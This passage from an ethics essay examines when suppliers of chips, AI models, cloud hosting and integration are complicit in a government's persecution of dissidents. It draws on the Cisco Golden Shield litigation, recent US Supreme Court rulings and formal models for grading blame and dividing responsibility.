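| Causal involvement (Petersson's minimum) | Passes | Passes | Passes only if the police used the model |
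| Tailoring | Not complicit | Not complicit | Complicit |

Tailoring a product makes a supplier complicit only if the adaptation serves the wrongdoing and the supplier knows this or is at fault for not knowing. A firm that translates the police's payroll software into the local language has tailored it, but the translation doesn't help the police make wrongful arrests. An engineer may adapt a model that is used for those arrests while honestly believing it will find missing children.

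The tailoring test is also too narrow, because it excuses a manager who knows exactly who his customer is and sells the standard service anyway. It will catch fewer suppliers as standard AI products improve. A police force once needed specialists to build a program that could sort letters by political opinion. With a general-purpose model, an officer may be able to do this by typing an instruction, without the developer tailoring anything.

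So a supplier that tailors what it sells to a wrong it knows about should count as complicit, but tailoring shouldn't be required. A supplier that sells a standard service is also complicit if it contributes to a particular customer's wrong, knew or should have known about that wrong, and can't claim the power company's exception.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The best-known allegations of tailoring concern Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of networking equipment. In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a violent campaign against Falun Gong, a religious movement with an estimated 70 to 100 million followers at the time. The authorities planned a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find followers through their internet use. In 2011 Falun Gong believers sued Cisco and two of its executives in California, alleging that the company had helped build the system and that the police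 had used it to identify, detain and torture them.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, gives the fullest account of the allegations in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). The plaintiffs say that the Chinese police chose Cisco in 2001 to submit a design, and that Cisco then won contracts to design much of the system. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong, which let the software identify individual believers, and added new ones in regular upgrades. The plaintiffs say the engineers also linked databases so that police across the country could share believers' profiles, including records of interrogations. Cisco allegedly trained the officers who used the system, among them agents of Office 610, the party body set up to suppress Falun Gong. The Human Rights Law Foundation (2021),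 which represents the plaintiffs, told the court that the system had a specific Falun Gong module.

The plaintiffs also say that Cisco knew what the system was for. Its brochures at Chinese trade shows allegedly offered help with the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, the Chinese Communist Party's term for its campaigns of persecution, and an internal presentation listed *douzheng* among the system's main purposes. Shareholders proposed human rights resolutions in seven different years between 2002 and 2010. The US State Department had reported on the detention and torture of believers every year since 1999.

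If all this is true, Cisco was complicit by every test. It promised to serve the campaign, knew about the abuses, and adapted its products to find the victims. It also seems to have made a difference, since the plaintiffs say China lacked the technology at the time to build such a system itself.

But no court has examined the evidence. Cisco asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage American judges must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. If Cisco instead sold the police the same routers it sold to banks, and Chinese engineers did the rest of the work, then it tailored nothing and probably did not intend to take part. Lepora and Goodin's test would still count against it, because anybody selling to the Chinese police in those years should have known about the State Department's reports. The allegation about the signature library is therefore the most important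 one to check, though disproving it wouldn't clear the company completely.

Cisco argued that its tools had lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit answered with a case from after the Second World War, in which a British tribunal convicted two men for selling Zyklon B, a delousing agent, to the SS. Selling it to somebody else would have been legal. In another case, a tribunal acquitted men whose company had supplied poison gas, because the evidence did not show that they knew what the buyers were doing with it. The contrast between the two cases supports judging suppliers by what they knew. A supplier may find it harder to know about a wrong when its product is general-purpose, but the product's lawful uses are no defence if the supplier does know.

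Cisco also pointed out that American export rules required a licence to sell batons and helmets to the Chinese police, but not to sell them networking equipment. The court replied that the government's decision not to regulate a sale in general doesn't protect a seller who uses the sale to assist in torture. This seems right morally too, because export rules cover classes of goods and don't account for what an exporter has learned about a particular buyer.

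American appeals courts had already split over the state of mind that complicity requires, much as philosophers have. Two required that the helper act with the purpose of advancing the crime, which is close to Kutz's view. The Ninth Circuit held that knowledge was enough. It added that the allegations would probably meet the stricter test too, because Cisco would not have won the contracts without tailoring its work to the authorities' illegal goals. Even if a company in that position cares only about money, its business plan includes the wrongdoer's success.

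### What the Supreme Court decided

On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit by six votes to three. The believers had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for violations of international law but doesn't itself give anybody a right to sue. In 2004 the Court had said that judges could recognise such rights in a few cases, with great care. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that judges may not create any new rights to sue.

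Her two main reasons were that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress, and that such lawsuits interfere with foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. So nobody could sue Cisco under the statute for aiding such violations. The majority left open three old kinds of claim, involving piracy, ambassadors and safe conduct.

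The one American plaintiff had also sued Cisco's executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" somebody to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the Act doesn't cover people who only help a torturer.

The ruling concerned who may sue and for what. It did not decide whether Cisco helped persecute Falun Gong, and the result would have been the same if Cisco had admitted every allegation. Cisco did not dispute before the Court that aiding and abetting these abuses violates international law. Suppliers misread the case if they cite it to show that such work is acceptable, as do critics who treat the allegations in the dissent as findings.

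Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought in her dissent that the Court had overruled its 2004 decision without admitting it. She doubted that the suit would harm relations with China, because Congress and the government had publicly condemned the persecution for years and China had not objected to the case, although it had objected in an earlier one. As for the worry about a flood of claims, a study had found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Her arguments are persuasive about this case but less so against the majority's claim that Congress should decide, since she had to rely on what Congress probably expected in 1789.

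### Twitter v. Taamneh and Cox v. Sony

Two other recent rulings bear more directly on ordinary suppliers because they are about what counts as helping. In 2017 an ISIS gunman killed Nawras Alassaf at a nightclub in Istanbul. His family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a law that does expressly cover people who aid and abet terrorism. The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead because it held that a platform could be liable if it had "generalized knowledge" that terrorists used its service (Knight Institute, 2022). The Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in the case.

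The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 2023. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had provided the same platforms to everyone, and their algorithms had matched ISIS's posts with users as they did any other content. The justices feared that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. They were also reluctant to punish the companies for merely failing to act, and wanted a link to the attack itself, not just to ISIS in general.

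This is close to the moral conclusion about the host with 50 unknown wrongdoers among its customers. But the ruling doesn't excuse every company that runs a standard service. The Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that a bank might be more exposed than a social media platform because it knows more about its customers. A cloud host falls between the two. It may know little about a customer who rents one server for a weekend, but it has account managers and support engineers for its largest customers.

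*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, is a harder case because the supplier knew which customers were at fault. Cox Communications provides internet access to millions of American homes. Sony and other music companies sent it notices identifying the connections used to copy songs illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices in two years and cut off 32 subscribers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

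All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a particular customer it knows will infringe is not enough. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to also protect AI companies, for example when users generate pictures that copy an artist's work.

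*Cox* defines "tailored" unusually narrowly, as describing a service with no substantial or commercially significant use except infringement, however much the supplier customised it for a particular customer. The Golden Shield might not have met that definition, because the Chinese police also used it for some legitimate law enforcement. Cisco's alleged brochures might have counted as inducement instead. *Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't govern claims about torture, but a company that adopted its definition as an ethical standard could customise surveillance systems for a secret police force as long as the systems also had substantial legitimate uses.

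Cox has a better moral excuse than the manager who renews the front company's contract. Internet access is nearly as necessary as electricity, a whole household may share one connection, and copying songs is a minor wrong compared with torture. Cox also sent warnings and suspended some accounts. It may still have done too little about the worst offenders, which would justify criticism but hardly a $1 billion award.

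### Why the legal threshold is higher

Holding a supplier legally liable goes further than criticising it, because the threat of damages also changes how suppliers treat innocent customers. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the internet customers named in complaints copies music illegally, doing £100 of damage, and that a court would award £100,000 for each one who does. Keeping a customer named in a complaint would then cost the provider £5,000 on average. If it earns £300 a year from each, it will drop them all. For every £100 of damage this prevents, 19 innocent households lose their internet connection.

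The threshold of "should have known" is also hard to apply fairly in court. People will reasonably disagree about which warnings a host should have noticed, and a company needs to know in advance what it may sell. It is easier to prove that a supplier induced the harm or built a product for it, and easier for suppliers to avoid doing either. A court's ruling could also commit the United States to the position that China tortured people and Cisco helped, whereas a philosopher or a newspaper can say so without that effect. When the Ninth Circuit revived the Cisco case, Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that it had turned the Alien Tort Statute into "a sword to punish foreign nations", according to the Daily Journal's *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case*.

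These are good reasons for some gap between law and morality, but they don't justify the same gap everywhere. The example of the 19 households depends on damages that far exceed the harm and on cutting people off from something they need. Neither applies to a company that designs surveillance systems for a police force known to torture people. The company has few such customers and can question each of them, and an innocent police force that loses a contract is harmed much less than a prisoner who is tortured.

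The law can also encourage suppliers to take care without making them liable for everything they fail to notice. American copyright law protects internet providers from liability if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor, who agreed with the majority that Cox should win but not with its reasoning, pointed out that a provider facing no liability has little reason to qualify for this protection. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* quotes her complaint that providers can now sell connections to every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

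The strongest objection to a high threshold is that it leaves victims without a remedy. A music company can still sue the people who copied its songs, but Falun Gong believers have little hope of compensation from the Chinese state, so a claim against the supplier may be the only one worth bringing. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed the Ninth Circuit's 2023 ruling for this reason and described the statute as an important way of holding companies accountable. The Supreme Court's majority answered that Congress, the president or other countries "may well provide redress", but the plaintiffs had already waited 15 years.

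In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, says he thinks the ruling makes it easier for American companies to assist repression abroad. He notes that victims can still try state and foreign courts, but regrets that the Court did not send the case back for judges to examine the evidence. This matters even to people who think the damages claim was misconceived, because a trial could have forced Cisco to produce its designs, contracts and engineers' messages, and might have cleared the company. Without a trial, outsiders still can't be sure whether the Falun Gong module existed.

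## Grading how much blame a complicit supplier bears

A cloud host that never asked about a suspicious customer and an engineering firm that built the customer's surveillance system may both be complicit in the same arrests, but few people would blame them equally. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree and make blame for it depend on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula in symbols. In words, it is:

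blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The part before the plus sign measures the supplier's blame for what it helped to bring about. The rest adds blame if the supplier wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. The formula covers only contributors, so it excludes co-principals and companies whose acts could not have affected the wrong.

### The four factors

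Badness means how serious the wrong is, not how wicked the wrongdoer is. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, police officers who are bullied into arresting dissidents may have an excuse, but the arrests are no less bad and the suppliers are no less to blame.

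A supplier's responsibility depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. Knowledge here includes what the supplier should have found out, but only if inquiry could have revealed it. If any of the three conditions is entirely missing, responsibility is zero, and blame is also zero because the formula multiplies both of its parts by responsibility.

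Companies in a supply chain often have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. A chip maker may know that a ministry persecutes dissidents without knowing that the ministry uses its chips. The developer of a transcription model may know that the ministry is a customer but believe that the calls being transcribed are kidnappers' calls, intercepted with a warrant.

Contribution has the most inputs, one of which is centrality, or how far the wrong depends on the supplier's help. To measure it, Lepora and Goodin consider every way the wrongdoer might carry out the wrong, weight each by its probability, and calculate what proportion of the total requires the supplier's help. Suppose a ministry has a 50 per cent chance of running its system on host A's servers, a 30 per cent chance of using host B, and a 20 per cent chance of using its own machines. A's service is necessary only in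 the first case, so its centrality is 0.5. Under Thompson's rule about two hosts, A is a contributor even if B would have stepped in, but on this measure B's willingness still lowers A's grade. This is awkward because each host in a market full of unscrupulous hosts then appears less blameworthy.

Proximity is the supplier's place in the chain of causes. The more choices and accidents that lie between its act and the wrong, the less it contributes. But a more distant supplier is often less able to reverse its contribution, which increases its blame. A chip maker is usually further from the wrong than a cloud host, but it cannot recall a processor it has sold, whereas the host can quickly suspend an account. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot recall it either.

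Help given after a wrong can also count if the wrong is part of a continuing practice. A host that publicly praises the ministry's "public safety programme" after the first arrests may encourage the next ones. In a précis of the book for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Lepora and Goodin also mention how often a party contributes. That would count more heavily against a host that provides its service every day than against a chip maker that shipped a single order.

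The supplier's part in the planning also matters. Lepora and Goodin contrast a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job to somebody else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. Suppliers that only follow a plan also differ in how responsive they are. One contractor may deliver exactly what the contract describes, although he can see it won't work, while another notices that the system misses dissidents who speak a regional dialect and fixes it without being asked.

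The last factor, shared purpose, is also a matter of degree. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011), which sets out an earlier version of the theory, adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George takes a job at a chemical weapons factory as a last resort to pay his bills, while Henry takes the same job because he wants chemical warfare to be more effective. Henry's conduct is worse even if the two men do identical work.

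A supplier that works for money may still share in the purpose. Lepora and Millum imagine a doctor who treats a prisoner between torture sessions because the torturers pay her to. She can earn her salary only by helping them, so she must intend to help them. A doctor who gives the same treatment because the prisoner asked for it need not intend to help the torturers, provided that she would withhold it if the prisoner refused. A firm whose bonus depends on how many dissidents its software finds resembles the paid doctor.

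### An interior ministry and its suppliers

Suppose an interior ministry uses AI to transcribe intercepted phone calls and flag dissidents for arrest. The ministry is the principal wrongdoer. We rate the badness of its wrongdoing at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving higher scores for worse wrongs such as mass killing.

The chip maker sells through a distributor and has never heard of the ministry's order, though it could have asked the distributor more about its customers. The developer sells a general transcription model to thousands of customers, but it could have noticed that one account was sending it an enormous number of telephone calls. The cloud host rents the ministry the servers that everything runs on. An integrator, a firm that assembles other companies' products into a working system, tailored the software that does the flagging.

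The host's responsibility changes during the contract. At first it acts freely (1.0) and has strong reason to realise that it is processing intercepted calls (0.8), but only moderate reason to think the purpose is wrong (0.5), since police in most countries intercept some calls lawfully. Multiplying these scores gives a responsibility of 0.4. Then a newspaper publishes a credible report, with leaked documents, that names the ministry's system and the host. The host now knows what it is contributing to (1.0) and has little reason to doubt that the purpose is wrong (0.9), so its responsibility rises to 0.9 if it carries on.

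| Supplier | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker selling through a distributor | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Developer of the transcription model | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Cloud host before the report | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Cloud host that continues after the report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Integrator that tailored the flagging | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.93 |

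The integrator gets 0.63 for its contribution and 0.3 for shared purpose, a total of 0.93. The score for shared purpose reflects that it is paid to find dissidents but has no grudge against them. The total may be too low, because a firm that designs and installs such a system might count as a co-principal. If every factor can reach 1, the total can reach 2, so 0.93 does not mean 93 per cent of the greatest possible blame.

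The host's score more than doubles although its service hasn't changed. The developer's and chip maker's scores would also more than double if they read the newspaper report and carried on. With responsibility at 0.9, the developer would score 0.324 and the chip maker 0.243, both higher than the host's score before the report. What a supplier knew when it acted can therefore matter more than which layer it occupies. A chip maker that had shipped its last order before the report would stay at 0.054.

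### Which rankings survive different inputs

Reasonable people could easily disagree by 0.1 about most of these inputs. If the developer's responsibility is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the developer scores 0.18 and ties with the host before the report. If the developer's contribution is also 0.5, it overtakes the host, so the order of those two deserves little weight.

The other rankings are less sensitive to errors in the figures. The chip maker scores more than the developer only if its responsibility and contribution figures are both 0.1 too low and the developer's are both 0.1 too high. The host's score for continuing after the report could fall to 0.288, but its score for its earlier conduct could rise only to 0.27. The integrator's score could fall to 0.666, still well above the continuing host's maximum of 0.54. Changing the badness figure can't reorder the suppliers that share none of the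 ministry's purpose, because it multiplies all their scores equally.

New facts can change the ranking far more than small disagreements about numbers, and can make a supplier that tailored its product less to blame than one that didn't. Suppose the ministry told the integrator that the software would find kidnapped children, and answered its sensible questions convincingly. The integrator's responsibility might then be 0.2 and its shared purpose zero, giving it a score of 0.126, slightly below the developer's.

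Or suppose that, after the report, the ministry threatens to imprison the host's local staff if the service stops. If voluntariness falls to 0.3, the host's responsibility falls to 0.27 and its score to about 0.12. A serious threat can reduce blame, but fear of losing a contract cannot. Lepora and Millum accept that threats to a doctor's life or family may excuse her complicity, but they give no moral weight to the profit or promotion she would gain from it. A host that opened a data centre in the country despite warnings about such threats would also have to explain that earlier decision.

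Any formula that gives more blame for more responsibility, contribution and shared purpose, not only multiplication, would put the suppliers in the table in the same order, because each is at least as high on every factor as the one above it. The arithmetic matters only when one supplier is higher on one factor and lower on another, and it is least reliable in those cases.

For example, the chip maker that knowingly carries on (responsibility 0.9, contribution 0.3) scores 0.243, and the host before the report (0.4 and 0.5) scores 0.18. But responsibility has no natural unit, so someone could just as well use the square roots of the responsibility figures, which keep the suppliers in the same order of responsibility. The host would then score worse, at about 0.28 to the chip maker's 0.26. The formula can't settle which ranking is right, so we have to argue about whether it is worse to carry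 on knowingly at a distance from the harm or to be careless close to it.

### Whether the factors should be multiplied

Multiplying the factors does handle excuses correctly. If we added the factors instead, a bank teller who opened the vault at gunpoint would still bear blame for the badness of the robbery. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, defends a similar formula, adapted from the philosophers Robert Nozick and David Brink, in which deserved blame is wrongfulness multiplied by responsibility. Responsibility ranges from 0 to 1, so a full excuse removes all the blame and a partial excuse removes some of it.

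But other formulas also allow an excuse to remove all blame. The cube root of responsibility × badness × contribution, for example, is still zero whenever one factor is zero, and it ranks suppliers in the same order. In the table, the continuing host scores 7.5 times as much as the chip maker, but with cube roots it scores only about twice as much. The moral argument gives no reason to prefer either ratio, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the host deserves 7.5 times the blame, let alone 7.5 times the fine.

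Tiffany warns against reading such formulas as measurements. A person's responsibility may have no precise percentage, and deserved blame may come only in rough intervals, or in kinds such as annoyance, ordinary resentment and disdain. Lepora and Goodin likewise offer their formula as a heuristic for making decisions. It is mainly useful for identifying which factor people disagree about. Two critics who both condemn the host may discover that one thinks it knew about the arrests, while the other thinks it didn't but should have.

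The formula's four factors also don't directly represent special duties. Lepora and Goodin recognise that such a duty makes a failure worse, as when a lifeguard ignores a drowning swimmer whom other bathers also ignore. If the host had promised human rights groups that it would check government customers, it would be more to blame than a host that had made no promise, even if their scores were the same.

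### Why shared purpose is not weighted by badness

The second part of the formula multiplies shared purpose by responsibility but not by badness, so a supplier to a minor wrong can score higher than a supplier to a grave one. Suppose a town council cheats motorists out of small parking fines, a wrong with a badness of 0.05. An integrator tailors the software for the fraud and shares the council's purpose to a degree of 0.4. With full responsibility and a contribution of 0.7, it scores 0.435, of which 0.4 comes from shared purpose. The host that knowingly keeps helping the interior ministry to arrest dissidents scores only 0.405, although the integrator should not be judged worse than the host.

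Someone could defend the formula by making the shared-purpose factor reflect how bad the purpose is, so that cheating motorists could never score as high as 0.4. Weighting the factor by badness as well would then count badness twice. But this makes the factor harder to use, because it no longer measures only how far the two parties want the same thing.

Lepora and Millum's earlier version seems better. They treat assistance and shared intention as the two dimensions of complicity, and weight the result by how bad the wrongful act is. One way to write this is responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose). The ministry's integrator then scores 0.9 and the council's 0.055, while the suppliers with no shared purpose keep their old scores. The ranking for the ministry doesn't change, and the parking fraud drops to a more sensible rank.

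In *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2017), part of a *Journal of Medical Ethics* symposium on the book, Philippe Calain writes that Lepora and Goodin left shared purpose out of their definition of complicity "perhaps controversially but in any case convincingly". Shared purpose enters the formula only as a factor that increases blame.

Shared purpose may change what a supplier is to blame for rather than increase how much blame it bears. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan call the range of things someone is to blame for the scope of their blame, and distinguish it from the degree. They argue that shared intentions widen the scope to include what other members of the group contribute. If so, the integrator that works closely with the ministry may have to answer for the officers' conduct during the arrests as well as for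 its own software. A single score can't show this, so a critic should state what each supplier is to blame for as well as how much.

### Blame for what others do, and for luck

A supplier's score depends on how bad another party's chosen act is. In *Complicity*, French (2016) finds it troubling to hold one agent morally accountable for another's acts and their consequences. Lepora and Goodin can reply that they blame the supplier for its own contribution, and only in light of what it could reasonably have expected at the time. If the ministry was only fining dissidents when the host signed the contract, and unexpectedly began torturing them a year later, the torture makes every later renewal worse but not the original signing.

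Grading by expectations also means that failure doesn't reduce blame. If the flagging software turned out useless and the police arrested nobody, the integrator would still score 0.93, whereas Petersson would blame it only for trying.

Tiffany argues that results can affect how much blame someone deserves. In Tiffany's example, Villanelle shoots Eve dead, while Oxana fires an identical shot that a falling chandelier stops. Villanelle can deserve more blame, on this view, because killing someone is a worse wrong than trying to, even when only luck separates the two. By the same reasoning, an integrator whose software put 300 people in prison can deserve more blame than one whose software crashed.

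The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose view Tiffany rejects, would say that the successful integrator is to blame for more things but not to a greater degree. This view suits grading suppliers, because they have to decide what to sell before anyone knows how well it will work. It also allows that the first integrator owes something to 300 prisoners, while the second has none to compensate.

### When a blameworthy contribution is still the right choice

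A supplier with a high score may still have been justified in continuing. Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but that other considerations can outweigh it. They would rather admit that the contributor is helping to do wrong for the sake of a greater good than use its pure intentions to deny any wrongdoing.

Lepora and Goodin's main real-world example is the refugee camps set up after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The forces that had committed the genocide controlled many of the camps, diverted aid and used the refugees as a human shield. Aid organisations that supplied food and medicine knew, or should have known, that they were strengthening those forces. Lepora and Goodin think that medical and logistical help was still right at the height of a cholera epidemic, but that organisations should refuse to intervene when the harm of their complicity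 would overwhelm the good they do.

Suppose the interior ministry's host also stores patient records for the country's public hospitals, under a single government contract. After the newspaper report appears, the host considers ending the contract. Leaving at once would spare about 80 people from arrest while the ministry looked for another host. But the hospitals would need three months to move their records, and the host's engineers and the hospitals' doctors estimate that 200 patients would die in the meantime. If the host cannot stop one service without the other, it should probably stay until the hospitals have moved.

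The hospitals' needs justify running only the services they depend on. Cloud services are separate products, so the host can often switch off transcription and leave the records running. If it can do that tomorrow, the patients give it no reason to keep transcribing. If it needs two weeks to separate them, it has an excuse for two weeks. That excuse ends once the hospitals have moved. The revenue from the ministry's contract never counts in favour of staying, just as the doctor's promotion didn't.

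Lepora and Millum insist that someone who accepts complicity should also minimise it. They describe a doctor who has to certify that a prisoner is fit for interrogation. The prisoner has a heart condition and wants to stay alive, so the doctor reports the risk to his heart but withholds anything else his torturers could use, such as his fears. The host should likewise limit its help by refusing upgrades and engineering support for the transcription system while moving the hospitals. It should also keep records that might help investigators later.

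Philosophers differ over whether a host that does all this is still to blame. On Tiffany's account, a fully justified act is not wrong overall, so there is nothing to blame. *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (Brock 2016) applies Lepora and Goodin's theory to people who buy sweatshop goods, and argues that they may be culpable even when buying is the best course available. It seems unfair to blame the host for choosing the best option it had, but the people arrested during those three months still have a complaint against it. The host should also answer for any delay it could have avoided and, if it could have foreseen the problem, for having tied the hospitals to the ministry's system.

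The lesser-evil argument is easy to abuse. In *Complicity and torture* (2016), his contribution to the symposium, Henry Shue accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong in order to lessen the victims' suffering, but he doubts, for two reasons, that this covers doctors in the CIA's programme of psychological torture. First, the torture aims to reduce prisoners to a compliant, childlike state, so a doctor can't rely on what they say they want. Second, the authorities control the situation so completely that she can do only what they require.

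In *On complicity and compromise: a reply* (2016), Lepora and Goodin answer that a doctor who refuses to treat a prisoner because he can't decide for himself abandons him with no alternatives or support. She may even reinforce the torturers' message that he is a child. This is a good answer about a patient who asks for help, but it helps little in the case of a cloud host. The dissidents haven't asked the host to stay. The hospitals may have, but they aren't the ones the ministry arrests.

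Shue's point about freedom to act is an even bigger problem for the host. If the ministry controls the account and forbids any change to the service, the host can't reduce the harm to dissidents by staying. It can only protect the patients, so it must defend its decision to stay on that ground alone. A host that claims to be restraining the ministry from within should be able to name something it has done for the dissidents against the ministry's wishes.

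## Dividing responsibility when many suppliers contributed

Grading blame can establish that an interior ministry's integrator behaved worse than its cloud host, but not how much of the harm each should answer for. People often look for percentages instead, assuming that these must add up to 100, so that if the ministry has 60 per cent of the responsibility, its suppliers have only 40 per cent to divide.

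### Why blame is not a pie

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that responsibility is a fixed total, so that each contributor's share shrinks as more join in. In *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) quote Michael Zimmerman's mocking advice to anyone who wants less responsibility, "Just invite a few more friends to participate," and explain the mistake with companies that pollute a river. Ten units of a chemical will wipe out a species of fish. Companies A and B each dump ten units, so either alone would have killed the fish. If company C also dumps ten units, dividing responsibility like a pie would cut A's share from a half to a third, although A has done exactly what it did before.

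On Kaiserman's view, a party's responsibility depends on its own relation to the outcome, and other parties' responsibility doesn't reduce it. Other contributors can still affect how much a party's own act achieves. If A and B each dump five of the ten units that kill the fish, A is less responsible than if it had dumped all ten, because its five units could not have killed the fish alone. B's responsibility isn't what lowers A's, since A would be no more responsible if the other five units had seeped out of a natural deposit.

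A host that says "the ministry is 100 per cent responsible for these arrests" may therefore be right and still be to blame, because the ministry's guilt does not reduce the host's.

Compensation has to add up to a fixed sum, such as the £100,000 a wrongly arrested man lost, so someone must decide how much each supplier pays. This is easy when each supplier contributed to a separate part of the harm. If host A transcribed 12,000 hours of illegally intercepted calls and host B transcribed 8,000, each can compensate the people whose calls it handled. A single wrongful arrest can't be divided this way, so the shares need some other basis.

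### Two ways to calculate shares

Suppose a wrongful arrest can happen only if a police force (the deployer), a chip maker, a model developer and at least one of two cloud hosts all take part. Both hosts take part, each running a full copy of the system.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern offer one way to score each party. They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that party. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, the outcome already depends on each of the winner's voters, so k is 0 and each voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. Anyone who did not help to cause the outcome scores 0.

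The arrest required the chip maker, the developer and the police. Each is decisive without any other change, so each has k = 0 and a score of 1. If host A had withdrawn, host B would have kept the system running, so A becomes decisive only if B withdraws too. The same is true of B, so each host has k = 1 and a score of 1/2.

These scores add up to 4, which is fine for measuring responsibility, but shares of a bill must add up to 1. We could scale the scores down, or use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose the five parties join the scheme one at a time. A party's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which its joining first makes the arrest possible.

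Five parties can join in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Host A makes the arrest possible only if the police, the chip maker and the developer have already joined and host B has not. A must therefore come fourth and B fifth, while the other three can come in any of 6 orders. A and B therefore each have a value of 6/120, or 0.05. The chip maker makes the arrest possible if it comes last, which happens in 24 orders, or if it comes fourth and one of the hosts comes last, which happens in 12. Its value is 36/120, or 0.30. The same reasoning gives the developer and the police 0.30 each.

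| Party | k | Chockler and Halpern's score | Payment if those scores are scaled to £100,000 | Shapley value | Payment by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police force (deployer) | 0 | 1 | £25,000 | 0.30 | £30,000 |
| Chip maker | 0 | 1 | £25,000 | 0.30 | £30,000 |
| Model developer | 0 | 1 | £25,000 | 0.30 | £30,000 |
| Cloud host A | 1 | 1/2 | £12,500 | 0.05 | £5,000 |
| Cloud host B | 1 | 1/2 | £12,500 | 0.05 | £5,000 |

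The chip maker scores the same as the police on both measures. The police chose the man and arrested him, while the chip maker may have sold its processors through a distributor and never heard of the force. They score the same because the arrest needed both of them, and the measures count nothing else. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral questions seem to need both. Treating the scores as a verdict on blame would therefore be a mistake.

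Each host's share shrinks sharply as more hosts are added. If the police had used host A alone, all four parties would have been necessary, and A would have owed £25,000 by the Shapley value. When the police hire B as well, A's share falls to £5,000 and the chip maker's rises from £25,000 to £30,000, although neither company has changed what it does. If ten hosts each ran a full copy, each would owe about £35. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern calls the 1/(k + 1) formula naive and suggests that 1/2ᵏ sometimes fits our intuitions better. That would make the problem worse, since each of the ten hosts would score 1/512 instead of 1/10.

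The Shapley value also depends on which parties are counted. If we add the power company as a sixth party, because the arrest also needed electricity, it owes £23,333 and the police's bill drops from £30,000 to £23,333. The police could keep reducing their bill by adding other suppliers that the arrest depended on.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs propose two conditions that rule out such results. First, a measure should not automatically give every necessary cause the same score. If one company dumps nine of the ten units needed to kill the fish and another dumps one, both are necessary causes, but the first company is surely more responsible. Second, a party's score should not fall when someone adds another independent cause. Both of our measures fail both conditions. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs would instead measure how close each cause came to being enough by itself. This works well for chemicals,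 which we can count in units. Chips and language models have no common unit, so nobody can say whether the chips made up nine tenths or one tenth of what caused an arrest.

Considering what each party knew helps more. Chockler and Halpern define a party's *degree of blame* as its average responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each man's degree of blame is 1/10.

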